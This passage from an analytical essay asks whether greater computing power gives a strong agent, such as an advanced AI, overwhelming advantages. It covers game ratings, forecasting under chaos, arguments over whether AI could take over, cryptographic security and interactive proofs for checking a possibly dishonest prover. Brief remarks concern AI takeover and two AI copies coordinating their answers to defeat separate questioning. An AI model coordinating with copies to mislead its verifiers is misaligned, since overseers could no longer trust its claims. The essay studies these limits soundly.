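Computers and programs improved over the same decades, so some of the improvement that the fitted lines link to computing power may have come from better programs. To check this, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in performance with changes in computing power from one data point to the next. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power was still 209 points. In chess, it fell to 93 points and was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Among the weather forecasts, only those for three days ahead still showed a significant effect. This test is demanding because programmers may need time to make good use of a new machine.

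Thompson and colleagues base their claim that computing power causes the gains mainly on engineers' experiments. The US weather agency, NOAA, tests a proposed upgrade by letting a calculation run past its normal deadline and checking whether the forecast improves. When IBM's engineers were planning the machine that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov, they expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points. The owners of these systems also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which would make little sense if more computing power did not help.

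The evidence is weakest for proteins. Only five of about 200 papers from prediction contests gave enough information to estimate the computing power used, and two of those described versions of AlphaFold, whose success owed much to a new method. In a separate experiment, researchers ran the same program, Rosetta, with more computing power. Thompson and colleagues describe the gains as 3 to 8 per cent per tenfold increase, but the coefficients in their table amount to less than one point out of 100. If the table is right, better methods probably account for most of the 6.7 points.

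The oil result comes from a single company, BP. Thompson and colleagues had planned to include three others, but two had too few data points and the third had implausible success rates. BP's gain also cannot continue for long, because two more tenfold increases would add 86 percentage points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100 per cent. Even so, a much smaller gain could pay for a large computer, because avoiding a single dry offshore well saves so much. Thompson and colleagues cite an average cost of $650 million per well.

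### From rating points to results

Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which turns a difference between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the strong agent's rating is d points higher, its expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If two agents are otherwise evenly matched, a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth 242 points, which gives an expected score of about 80 per cent. A hundredfold advantage, worth 484 points, gives 94 per cent, and a thousandfold advantage would give 98.5 per cent. On this measure, increases beyond a hundredfold add little.

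The same figures can be expressed as odds, which matter more to an opponent than rating points do. The ratio of the strong agent's expected score to the weak agent's is 10^(d/400). If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, then d = 242·log₁₀R, and the ratio is R^(242/400), or about R^0.6. The odds therefore grow as a power of R, although the rating gap grows only logarithmically. The exponent is below 1, so returns still diminish, but an R of one million would give odds of about 4,300 to 1.

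A small edge on each move can add up to a large edge over a game. Suppose a chess game lasts 40 moves a side, the first player to blunder loses, and the game is a draw if neither blunders. The strong agent blunders on 1 per cent of its moves and the weak agent on 2 per cent. The strong agent then wins about 47 per cent of games, loses 23 per cent and draws 30 per cent, for an expected score of 62 per cent. Over a match of 100 games, its chance of scoring more than half the points is above 99 per cent.

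*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar calculation for a chess program rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The program's expected score is about 94 per cent per game, which the essay treats as its chance of winning. On that assumption, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. With a single tenfold advantage in computing power, the chance of winning is 80 per cent per game and, by the same method, 94 per cent per match.

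Treating the expected score as a chance of winning ignores draws, which are common between strong players. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), DeepMind's program AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match against the leading program, Stockfish. That is 64 per cent of the points, but a player that never loses needs just one win to take a match. At the same rate of wins and draws, AlphaZero would have won 81 per cent of five-game matches and 99.9 per cent of 20-game matches, and tied the rest.

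### Smaller gains near perfect play

The gain from extra computing power must eventually fall below 242 points, because no player can improve on perfect play. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a neural network to play chess for two and a half days on eight graphics chips, then varied how much it searched before each move. Its rating rose from 1,658 without search to 2,456 with 100 searches per move. The next three tenfold increases in searches added 469, 189 and 137 points. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, and the largest searches examined several lines of play at once, which may have weakened the network's play somewhat.

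Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters to imitate the first one. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached 2,873, about the same as the larger one with 1,000 searches, so a hundred times as many searches only just made up for its less accurate evaluation of positions.

Stockfish is closer to perfect play, and extra time helps it less. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports matches in which version 14 had up to eight times as much time as the stronger version 17. With eight times the time, version 14 gained 183 points when version 17 had 10 seconds per game plus a small allowance per move, and 118 points when version 17 had 60 seconds.

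Both of those figures come from openings that favour one side. From balanced openings, eight times as much thinking time added only 64 points in the longer games, and 92 per cent of game pairs (the same opening played twice, with colours swapped) ended level. These results suggest that part of the decline comes from draws, since a player with a large advantage in search cannot win if the opponent is good enough to draw. An enthusiast's tests in *time odds matches* showed the same tendency, with 83 to 89 per cent of games drawn when one copy of Stockfish 14 had twice as long as another.

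Extra time helped less in the longer games, so the older program needed a larger increase in time to match the newer one. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to match Stockfish 17 in the shorter games, and an estimated 16 times as long in the longer ones. The Stockfish project told users of version 14 that upgrading would let them analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality.

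Gains from extra computing time can shrink for reasons other than draws. In Fog of War chess, players cannot see most of their opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes matches of 10,000 games between copies of the program Obscuro, in which one copy had twice as much time per move as the other. The copy with more time scored 56.4 per cent with an eighth of a second against a sixteenth, but only 52.3 per cent with 16 seconds against eight, although just 16 per cent of the games at these longer limits were draws. Doubling the time added about 45 Elo points in the faster match and 16 in the slower one.

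A weak agent can also become harder to beat by using tools that others have built. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* reports that draws between human chess players increased after a much stronger version of Stockfish became free during the Covid pandemic. The timing is consistent with both sides using it to prepare, but the data do not show who used it, and other changes in the same period might explain the increase.

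### Computing power spent on answering

Language models can also use extra computing power after training, by writing longer reasoning, running tools or trying again. This use is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how results changed with larger token budgets on seven sets of difficult tasks. The table shows the average gain for six models on four of those sets.

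| Tasks | Token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about six points for each tenfold increase in budget. On HealthBench, they barely rose even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The software result is less informative because the budget did not double. Gains varied greatly between models, and the mathematics test used only 12 problems.

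Extra tokens helped more when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even the 8.3-point figure may be too high for ordinary use, because the model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most sets of tasks.

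A better model can make a larger token budget more useful, just as newer satisfiability programs made better use of newer computers. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder problems and did so more reliably. On short hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens. The newest model dates from April 2026, so these results probably understate what later models can do with the same budget.

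*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and also found that performance on several tests rose with the logarithm of computing power and then leveled off. Performance leveled off with less computing on easy tests than on hard ones, and extra computing did not solve problems that were beyond a model's reasoning ability. Because the paper compared different models, part of the pattern may reflect differences in how developers trained them.

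*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested several ways of using extra computing power on eight models. The best achievable score kept rising with the compute budget, but no single strategy was best for every model and problem. An agent can therefore waste a large compute budget by using the wrong strategy.

Returns look steeper when measured by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that this length rises roughly as a power of the computing used in training, over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. Training is a different use of computing from answering, but the choice of scale matters here as it does in chess. Task length has no maximum, so it can keep rising after a score out of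 100 would have levelled off.

### Why chaos limits prediction

Chaotic systems are the hardest case for a strong agent, because small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. Suppose an agent measures the present state with an error of e₀ and the error multiplies by g in each step. After N steps, the error is e₀·gᴺ. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a size E, the agent can predict

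N = log(E/e₀)/log g

steps ahead. Measuring P times more precisely divides e₀ by P, which adds log P/log g steps. The forecasting horizon therefore grows with the logarithm of precision, just as the largest solvable size grows with the logarithm of the budget when costs are exponential.

Extra computing power adds even less if greater precision requires many more steps. Suppose that P times the precision takes P³ times as many steps, as with the blocks in a weather program. A million times the computing power then gives 100 times the precision. If errors doubled every day, the agent could predict about 6.6 days further ahead, provided that its instruments also became 100 times more precise. Without better measurements, errors in the starting data would soon spoil the forecast, however precise the calculation.

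Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example in which physics limits the measurements too. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. Two balls on slightly different paths hit a curved disk at slightly different angles, so they bounce off in different directions. Heninger's calculation has three steps:

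1. If the paths are a small distance b apart, the angles at which the balls strike the surface differ by at least b/r, where r is the disk's radius.
2. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so the difference between the directions doubles to at least 2b/r.
3. By the time the balls have travelled a distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2Lb/r apart. With L = 5 and r = 2, this is 5b.

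The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it is at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is larger than a disk's radius, so an agent could no longer tell whether the ball would hit the next disk. Measuring the ball's position more precisely would not easily help, because under quantum mechanics that makes its speed less certain.

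A millionfold improvement in precision adds log(10⁶)/log 5, or about 8.6 bounces. An agent that can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict at most about three bounces, and one with atomic precision can predict fewer than 12. The second agent predicts nearly four times as many bounces, which is a large relative advantage, but it has reached the limit, and more computing power will not get it past a dozen.

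### Whether long-range planning rewards ability

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply a similar argument to companies and countries. They accept that AI may far surpass people at processing information, but argue that this ability helps less with longer-term plans, because the results depend on many people and events that nobody can predict. Unlike a bridge design, which engineers can test before anyone builds it, a ten-year company strategy can't be judged with confidence until somebody has followed it.

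Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI. Both do excellent short-term work, so the second gains only from better long-term strategy, and they expect that gain to be small. They think a strong agent would have to outperform people who use AI tools themselves, which is much harder than outperforming people without them.

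In weather forecasting, complex models clearly beat simple rules a few days ahead but lose that advantage over longer periods. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, advises concentrating on questions of middling difficulty, because simple rules are good enough for the easiest questions and no method does well on the hardest.

The weather data from Thompson and colleagues show that such a decline need not begin early. A tenfold increase in computing power went with an improvement in forecast accuracy of 0.33 °F at three and five days and 0.30 °F at seven, although only the three-day figure passed the stricter test. The advantage must fade eventually, since nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. We cannot infer from weather records how quickly it fades in business or politics.

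Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of large companies averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.2 for doctors and 0.7 for members of parliament. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

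But the same data show that chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. This could mean that ability matters more when there is more to manage, or that larger companies can be more selective. Either way, the differences among people are small compared with those between agents with an R of a million, so they are a poor guide to what a much stronger agent could do.

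One reader of the essay also objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. Another doubted that engineers and scientists work mainly on short-term goals. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and the value of Hamilton's plan was not obvious until then.

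### Steering what one cannot predict

An agent that cannot predict a system may still be able to control it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

Pinball shows why control can need much less precision than prediction. Suppose an agent could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the agent would correct it again. It could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, even though the same precision would let it predict only about three bounces ahead.

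Heninger notes that skilled pinball players also keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table, by catching it with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it to them. Part of their skill is choosing where on the table to play. Similarly, a company that cannot forecast demand far in advance might shorten its delivery times so that it needs to forecast only a week ahead.

Control requires frequent measurements, access to the system and enough force to change its course. An agent may have all of these for a pinball and none of them for a hurricane. Rivals may also steer the same system in other directions. The weak agent can use feedback too, and it may do nearly as well as the strong one if the corrections are simple.

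Chaos also limits people, but they have still found many things they can predict and control. The limit on predicting pinball therefore doesn't show that a stronger agent would find little more to exploit. Showing that would require evidence that people have already found most of the world's predictable patterns.

### When advantages compound

The fifth premise fails if an agent can use each gain to obtain the next. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that small advantages can accumulate into overwhelming ones, and gives the example of an investor who earns 1 per cent a year more than the market. If the market returns 7 per cent and the investor 8, the investor has 59 per cent more after 50 years. For a billionaire that is a large sum, but an agent gaining at this rate would take over an economy slowly. An agent that gained 1 per cent on its rivals every week would have 68 per cent more than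 them after one year and 13 times as much after five.

Advantages can also multiply within a single project. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that a scientific result may depend on several qualities at once, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If a project has ten stages and the strong agent does 10 per cent better at each, its result is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as good. The essay uses this pattern to explain how small differences between people could lead to very different careers. Barak and Edelman, by contrast, take modest test scores among leaders as evidence that ability matters little.

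Whether a lead in computing power compounds depends on how contests divide the rewards. Suppose two companies compete for many contracts and spend all their income on next year's computers, which last one year. Ignoring draws, let the odds of winning a single game be R^0.6, as in the chess data. The table shows how R changes if it starts at 10.

| Each contract goes to the winner of | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
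|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | 10 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| A three-game match | 10 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| A five-game match | 10 | 16 | 31 | 82 |

When a single game decides each contract, a company with ten times the computing power wins only four times as many contracts, so the companies draw closer together. A five-game match makes the better player more likely to win, and the company with ten times the computing power then wins 16 times as many contracts. Its lead grows faster every year, even though extra computing power still brings diminishing returns in ability at the game itself.

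Longer matches represent any arrangement that rewards the better competitor more reliably, such as a market where customers compare products many times before they choose. The result also depends on the exponent of 0.6, which comes from chess and may be quite different in other industries. If the exponent were above 1, the lead would grow even with single games. Near perfect play, the exponent would be lower, and the weaker company might catch up under all three rules.

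## What a weak agent can hide from a strong one, and what it can check

Two companies that bid for the same contracts face the same task, so extra computing power helps directly. A weak agent does better when it can choose the problem that the strong agent has to solve, as it can with encryption. Whoever encrypts a message picks a secret key, which is a string of bits, and anyone else who wants to read the message has to find the key or a way to read it without the key.

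A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the length of an exhaustive search but adds very little work for the person using the key. AES, a very widely used cipher, scrambles each block of a message 10 times with a 128-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore takes about 40 per cent more work to use, but about 3 × 10³⁸ times as long to find by exhaustive search.

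Cryptographers define a system's security level as the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps needed to break it. A good cipher with a k-bit key has a security level of k, so an agent whose opponent has R times its resources can cancel that advantage by adding log₂R bits to its key. That is 20 bits if R is one million, and 70 bits if R is about 10²¹, the ratio between the data centre Colossus 2 and a person calculating by hand.

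Secrets that must last need a further margin, because an attacker can store a message and wait for faster computers. If computing power kept doubling every nine months, 30 years of secrecy would take another 40 bits. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would roughly halve the number of bits of security, but doubling the key length would make up for this.

### The energy needed to break a key

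In 2009 a team that included Emmanuel Thomé factored a 768-bit number. He later estimated that the energy this took, about half a million kilowatt-hours, could have brought two Olympic swimming pools to the boil. *Universal security*, by Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé, turned this comparison into a scale for comparing cryptographic systems. The table gives the key lengths that would take as much energy to break as it takes to bring a given amount of water from 20 °C to the boil.

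| Energy | Key for a cipher such as AES | RSA key |
|---|---|---|
| Boil an Olympic swimming pool | 65 bits | 745 bits |
| Boil a day's rain in the Netherlands | 80 bits | 1,130 bits |
| Boil Lake Geneva | 90 bits | 1,440 bits |
| Boil all the water on Earth | 114 bits | 2,380 bits |
| The Sun's output for a year | 140 bits | 3,730 bits |
| The mass-energy of the observable universe | 256 bits | 14,954 bits |

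Adding only 24 bits to a key multiplies the energy needed to break it by about 17 million, which is the difference between boiling Lake Geneva and boiling all the water on Earth. Breaking a 128-bit AES key would take enough energy to boil all the Earth's water 16,000 times.

The scale assumes software on the computers of around 2010. If efficiency has doubled every 2.7 years since then, as it has for graphics chips, boiling Lake Geneva would now correspond to about 96 bits. At Landauer's limit, a year of the Sun's output would allow 2¹⁸¹ erasures. That is 41 doublings more than the 140 in the table, because testing a key takes many operations and real chips use far more than the minimum energy for each. Lloyd's limit for the whole universe since the Big Bang is about 2³⁹⁹ operations, so physical limits don't quite rule out trying every 256-bit key. Trying every 400-bit key would exceed even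 Lloyd's limit, and an ordinary phone could use a key of that length.

### Why RSA keys are so much longer

AES works only if both people already have the same key. RSA, invented in 1977, lets people communicate secretly without sharing a key first. The receiver publishes a large number, the product of two primes. Anyone can use this number to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires knowing the primes.

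An attacker does not have to try every possible prime, because the number field sieve is much faster. The number of steps it takes to factor a number N is roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The cube root makes the exponent grow slowly. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits raises its security level by only 30, from 76 to 106, according to estimates by Lenstra and colleagues, whereas doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits raises it by 128. Some people in the field have missed this difference and used 128-bit RSA keys, believing they gave 128-bit security. Breaking even a 242-bit RSA key takes no more energy than boiling half a teaspoon of water.

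RSA still favours the defender. With schoolbook arithmetic, decryption takes on the order of n³ steps for an n-bit key, so going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the defender's work by eight and the attacker's by about a billion. But the defender must add more computation than with AES to get this advantage. Raising RSA's security level from 128 to 256 bits requires a key nearly five times as long and about 116 times as much work for each decryption.

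### When the attacker's cost is only the square

In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student, devised an earlier way for two strangers to agree on a key. Suppose that Alice and Bob can communicate only in public:

1. Alice makes n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve. Each contains a different key and a random label.
2. She sends all the puzzles to Bob, who picks one at random and solves it.
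3. Bob announces the label he found. Alice looks up the key that goes with it, and now they share a secret.

An eavesdropper sees the label but does not know which puzzle contained it, so she has to solve about half of them, which takes n²/2 steps. Alice and Bob each do roughly n steps.

A quadratic gap between the users' work and the attacker's gives little protection when R is large. If Alice and Bob each spend a billion steps, the attack takes 5 × 10¹⁷ steps. Colossus 2 can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, so it would finish in under a millisecond. To keep the key safe from Colossus 2 for a year, Alice would have to make and send about 260 trillion puzzles. If the attacker then had a million times as much computing power, she would need a thousand times as many puzzles, while an AES user would need only 20 more bits of key.

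Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no scheme of this kind can force an attacker to do more than about the square of the defender's work, if its only tool is a function that scrambles its input with no usable pattern. A larger gap requires a problem with more mathematical structure, such as factoring. Attackers can exploit that structure too, as Shor's algorithm does with the repeating patterns that multiplication creates.

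### What the security levels assume

The key lengths in the table reflect the best published attacks. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, describe the security levels of AES and RSA as conjectures, though extensively studied ones. A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to confirm them, because it would establish only worst-case hardness, and encryption needs randomly chosen keys to be hard to find. Factoring is also probably not NP-complete, so it could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

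In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, the cryptographer Bas Westerbaan (2023) wrote that designers hope breaking a system will take some minimum effort, but have sometimes misjudged that minimum because they did not know of certain tricks. He also wrote that some problems may have no solution much faster than the known ones, in which case even future AI would make no difference.

One kind of encryption, the one-time pad, is secure without relying on any unproven conjecture. The key is a random string as long as the message, and the sender combines the two letter by letter. For every possible message of that length, some key decrypts the text to it, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns only the length. But the two people must share a new key in advance for every message, and using a key twice can reveal both messages.

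The standard definition of a security level counts the time an attack takes to run, but not the time needed to find or prepare it. Bernstein and Lange show that, by this definition, AES-128 and several other systems fall well short of the 128 bits people expect. For a common elliptic-curve system, a large precomputed table would cut each later attack from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵. Preparing the table would take about 2¹⁷¹ steps, so the attack does not threaten users in practice. This is the same problem as the lookup table in the discussion of lower bounds. Bernstein and Lange recommend a definition that counts the size of the attacker's hardware as well as its running time, and that includes only attacks somebody can actually construct.

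### Mistakes that make keys easy to find

Attackers usually have easier options than trying every key. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming mistake in the operating system Debian left its key generator with only 32,768 possible starting values for each type and length of key. The keys were as long as before, but their security level was about 15. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys.

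Guessing a secret is also never harder than trying all its plausible values. In late November 2026, the technologist Charles Hoskinson wanted to prove that he knew the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper without revealing it. He posted a hash of the title, a string that anyone could recompute once they knew the title. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate likely titles until one produced the same hash. This worked even though the hash function was sound, because a research paper has far fewer likely titles than a random key has possible values.

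Stronger agents are likely to find more of these mistakes. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The weak agent can use similar tools to look for flaws in its own software first, but an attacker needs only one serious flaw that it failed to fix. Changing systems in a hurry can also add new flaws. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised users not to rush to replace their keys after AI found a new theoretical attack, because a mistake in the replacement was the greater risk.

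### What AI found in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. Mythos Preview also found a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. Neither result affected systems in use.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to develop and verify the attack on HAWK. For the smallest keys, the work needed fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The estimated number of logic-gate operations fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the middle size and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the largest. On the middle size, the new method helps an attacker as much as having 4.4 trillion times the hardware. The attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys remain a good defence. The largest size is now harder to break than the middle one was before the attack.

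Anthropic's next result, on 30 November, concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography is a leading way to protect data from quantum computers. A typical system keeps a list of numbers secret and publishes many weighted sums of them, each with a small random error. School algebra would recover the numbers from exact sums, but nobody knows a fast general method that works despite the errors.

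To save space, the US standards use structured lattices, in which one row of 256 weights determines the next 255 rows, so a system stores 256 numbers instead of 65,536. Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. If the row length is n and the number of structured blocks stays fixed, the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

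An advance like this can leave the keys people actually use as hard to break as before. Suppose the best earlier attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(16·(log₂n)²). These formulas are invented, but they have the right kind of growth.

| Row length, n | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² steps | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2²³⁰⁴ steps |
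| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps |

The new attack is faster only when n exceeds about 4,800. For shorter rows it is far slower, so nobody would use it.

The real attack is in this position too. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against the US standards, the attack takes vastly more computation than earlier ones, which are themselves far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest keys. The standards also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so the new algorithm does not get the long rows it needs. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them.

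It is less clear how long this will last. In the invented example, lowering the 16 in the exponent to 2 would make the attacks equally fast at n = 256, and lowering it to 1 would bring the new attack down to 2⁶⁴ steps. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break. Aaronson, who wrote before the paper was out, agreed that there was no imminent danger but stressed that constants often improve. He had wondered for years why the standards did not use unstructured lattices, which need longer keys but give an attacker less to exploit.

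Anthropic's search also found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The review group considers this meaningful support for the unstructured systems, and asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent. A hardness conjecture becomes more credible when a strong agent tries and fails to refute it, provided the agent reports its failures.

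On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics, not the software, of some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later.

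These findings weaken part of Adams's case. Complexity theory has not proved that any of the systems in the table is hard to break, yet in April 2026 Adams cited its strength as a mathematical structure to explain why few serious people expected AI to make cryptography obsolete. His conclusion may still be right, since both companies recommend replacing the weakened systems with other cryptography, not abandoning cryptography.

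A secret method gives a strong agent an advantage that its opponents cannot measure. A weak agent that knows R can add log₂R bits, but it cannot calculate how many to add against an attack it has never heard of. It can reduce the risk by encrypting each message with two systems that depend on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break both. The review group recommends such hybrids and software that makes it easy to replace one system quickly.

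### Checking an answer without finding it

A gap like the one between defender and attacker also helps a weak agent when it cooperates with a strong one. The strong agent may offer the answer to a problem that the weak agent could never solve, and the weak agent has to decide whether to believe it. For a "yes" answer to an NP problem, the weak agent can ask for a certificate, which is quick to check. For example, if the strong agent claims to have factored a 2,048-bit number, the weak one can multiply the factors to check. The check works regardless of how the strong agent found the certificate or whether it is honest.

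Some claims that an answer is the best possible also have short certificates. Suppose a bakery earns one euro on each loaf and each cake. A loaf takes 1 kilogram of flour and 2 hours of oven time, a cake takes 2 kilograms and 1 hour, and the bakery has 4 kilograms and 5 hours. It can make two loaves and one cake, for three euros. Adding the kilograms and hours together shows that no plan earns more. Every item uses 3 of the 9 available, so the bakery can make at most three items. Every linear program that has a best plan has a certificate like this one.

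"No" answers to NP problems are harder to certify. A claim that a formula has no solution, or that no shorter tour exists, concerns every possible assignment or tour. Most complexity theorists expect some of these claims to have no short certificate, although nobody has proved it. Helsgaun found a tour of the 81,998 South Korean bars, and proving that no shorter one exists took years of processor time.

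### Interactive proofs

A weak agent can check many more claims if it can ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. A friend who sees no difference can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

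Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this idea into interactive proofs in the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has only polynomial time but can make random choices. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

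The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found around 1990, lets a verifier check how many solutions a formula has without searching for them. For the formula "x or y", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Its sum over all four assignments of x and y is therefore the number of solutions. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

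1. The prover claims that the sum is 3.
2. It adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, which agrees with the claim.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. Since x + 1 is then 6, the prover must now show that the values for x = 5 add up to 6.
4. The prover puts x = 5 into the expression and sends 5 − 4y. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6, as it should.
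5. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and gets 5 − 28 = −23. It then works out the original expression for x = 5 and y = 7, which is 5 + 7 − 35 = −23. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims there are four solutions. Sending x + 1 would expose the lie, so it sends an expression whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. But two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at x = 0. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover has another false claim to defend. With x = 5, it must show that the values add up to 11 when they really add up to 6. It can lie again in the next round, but the verifier calculates the final value for itself.

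In this example, a dishonest prover can deceive the verifier at most about 2 per cent of the time. With a 61-bit prime instead of 101, its chance would be less than one in 10¹⁸. More computing power does not improve those odds, because a false claim passes only if the verifier happens to make certain random choices. This guarantee is a theorem, so no better algorithm can break it, whereas one could break AES or RSA.

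A formula with 60 variables takes 60 rounds like these. The verifier does a modest amount of arithmetic in each, while the honest prover has to add up about 10¹⁸ values.

Adi Shamir soon showed that the method works for every problem in PSPACE. He rewrote such problems as long chains of "for every" and "there is", and translated each link into arithmetic on polynomials. Extra rounds keep the polynomials from becoming too complicated to send. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can find the best strategy any prover could use by going through the possible conversations one at a time. Interactive proofs therefore cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, a theorem written as IP = PSPACE.

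In the version of Go that ends after n² moves, a strong agent could thus convince a weak one that Black can force a win from a certain position. No short certificate seems possible, since a winning strategy has to include a reply to every sequence of moves by White. By conversing, the agents avoid having to write out the whole strategy.

A verifier can check even more by questioning two provers separately. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that if the provers cannot communicate, the verifier can check every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. The verifier compares their answers, as police do with suspects in separate rooms. Two copies of the same AI might be hard to isolate from each other in this sense, because each could predict the other's answers.

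### Delegating a computation

The honest prover in Shamir's theorem may need exponential time. In practice, a weak agent wants to check work that a real data centre can finish, and checking has to take much less computation than doing the work.

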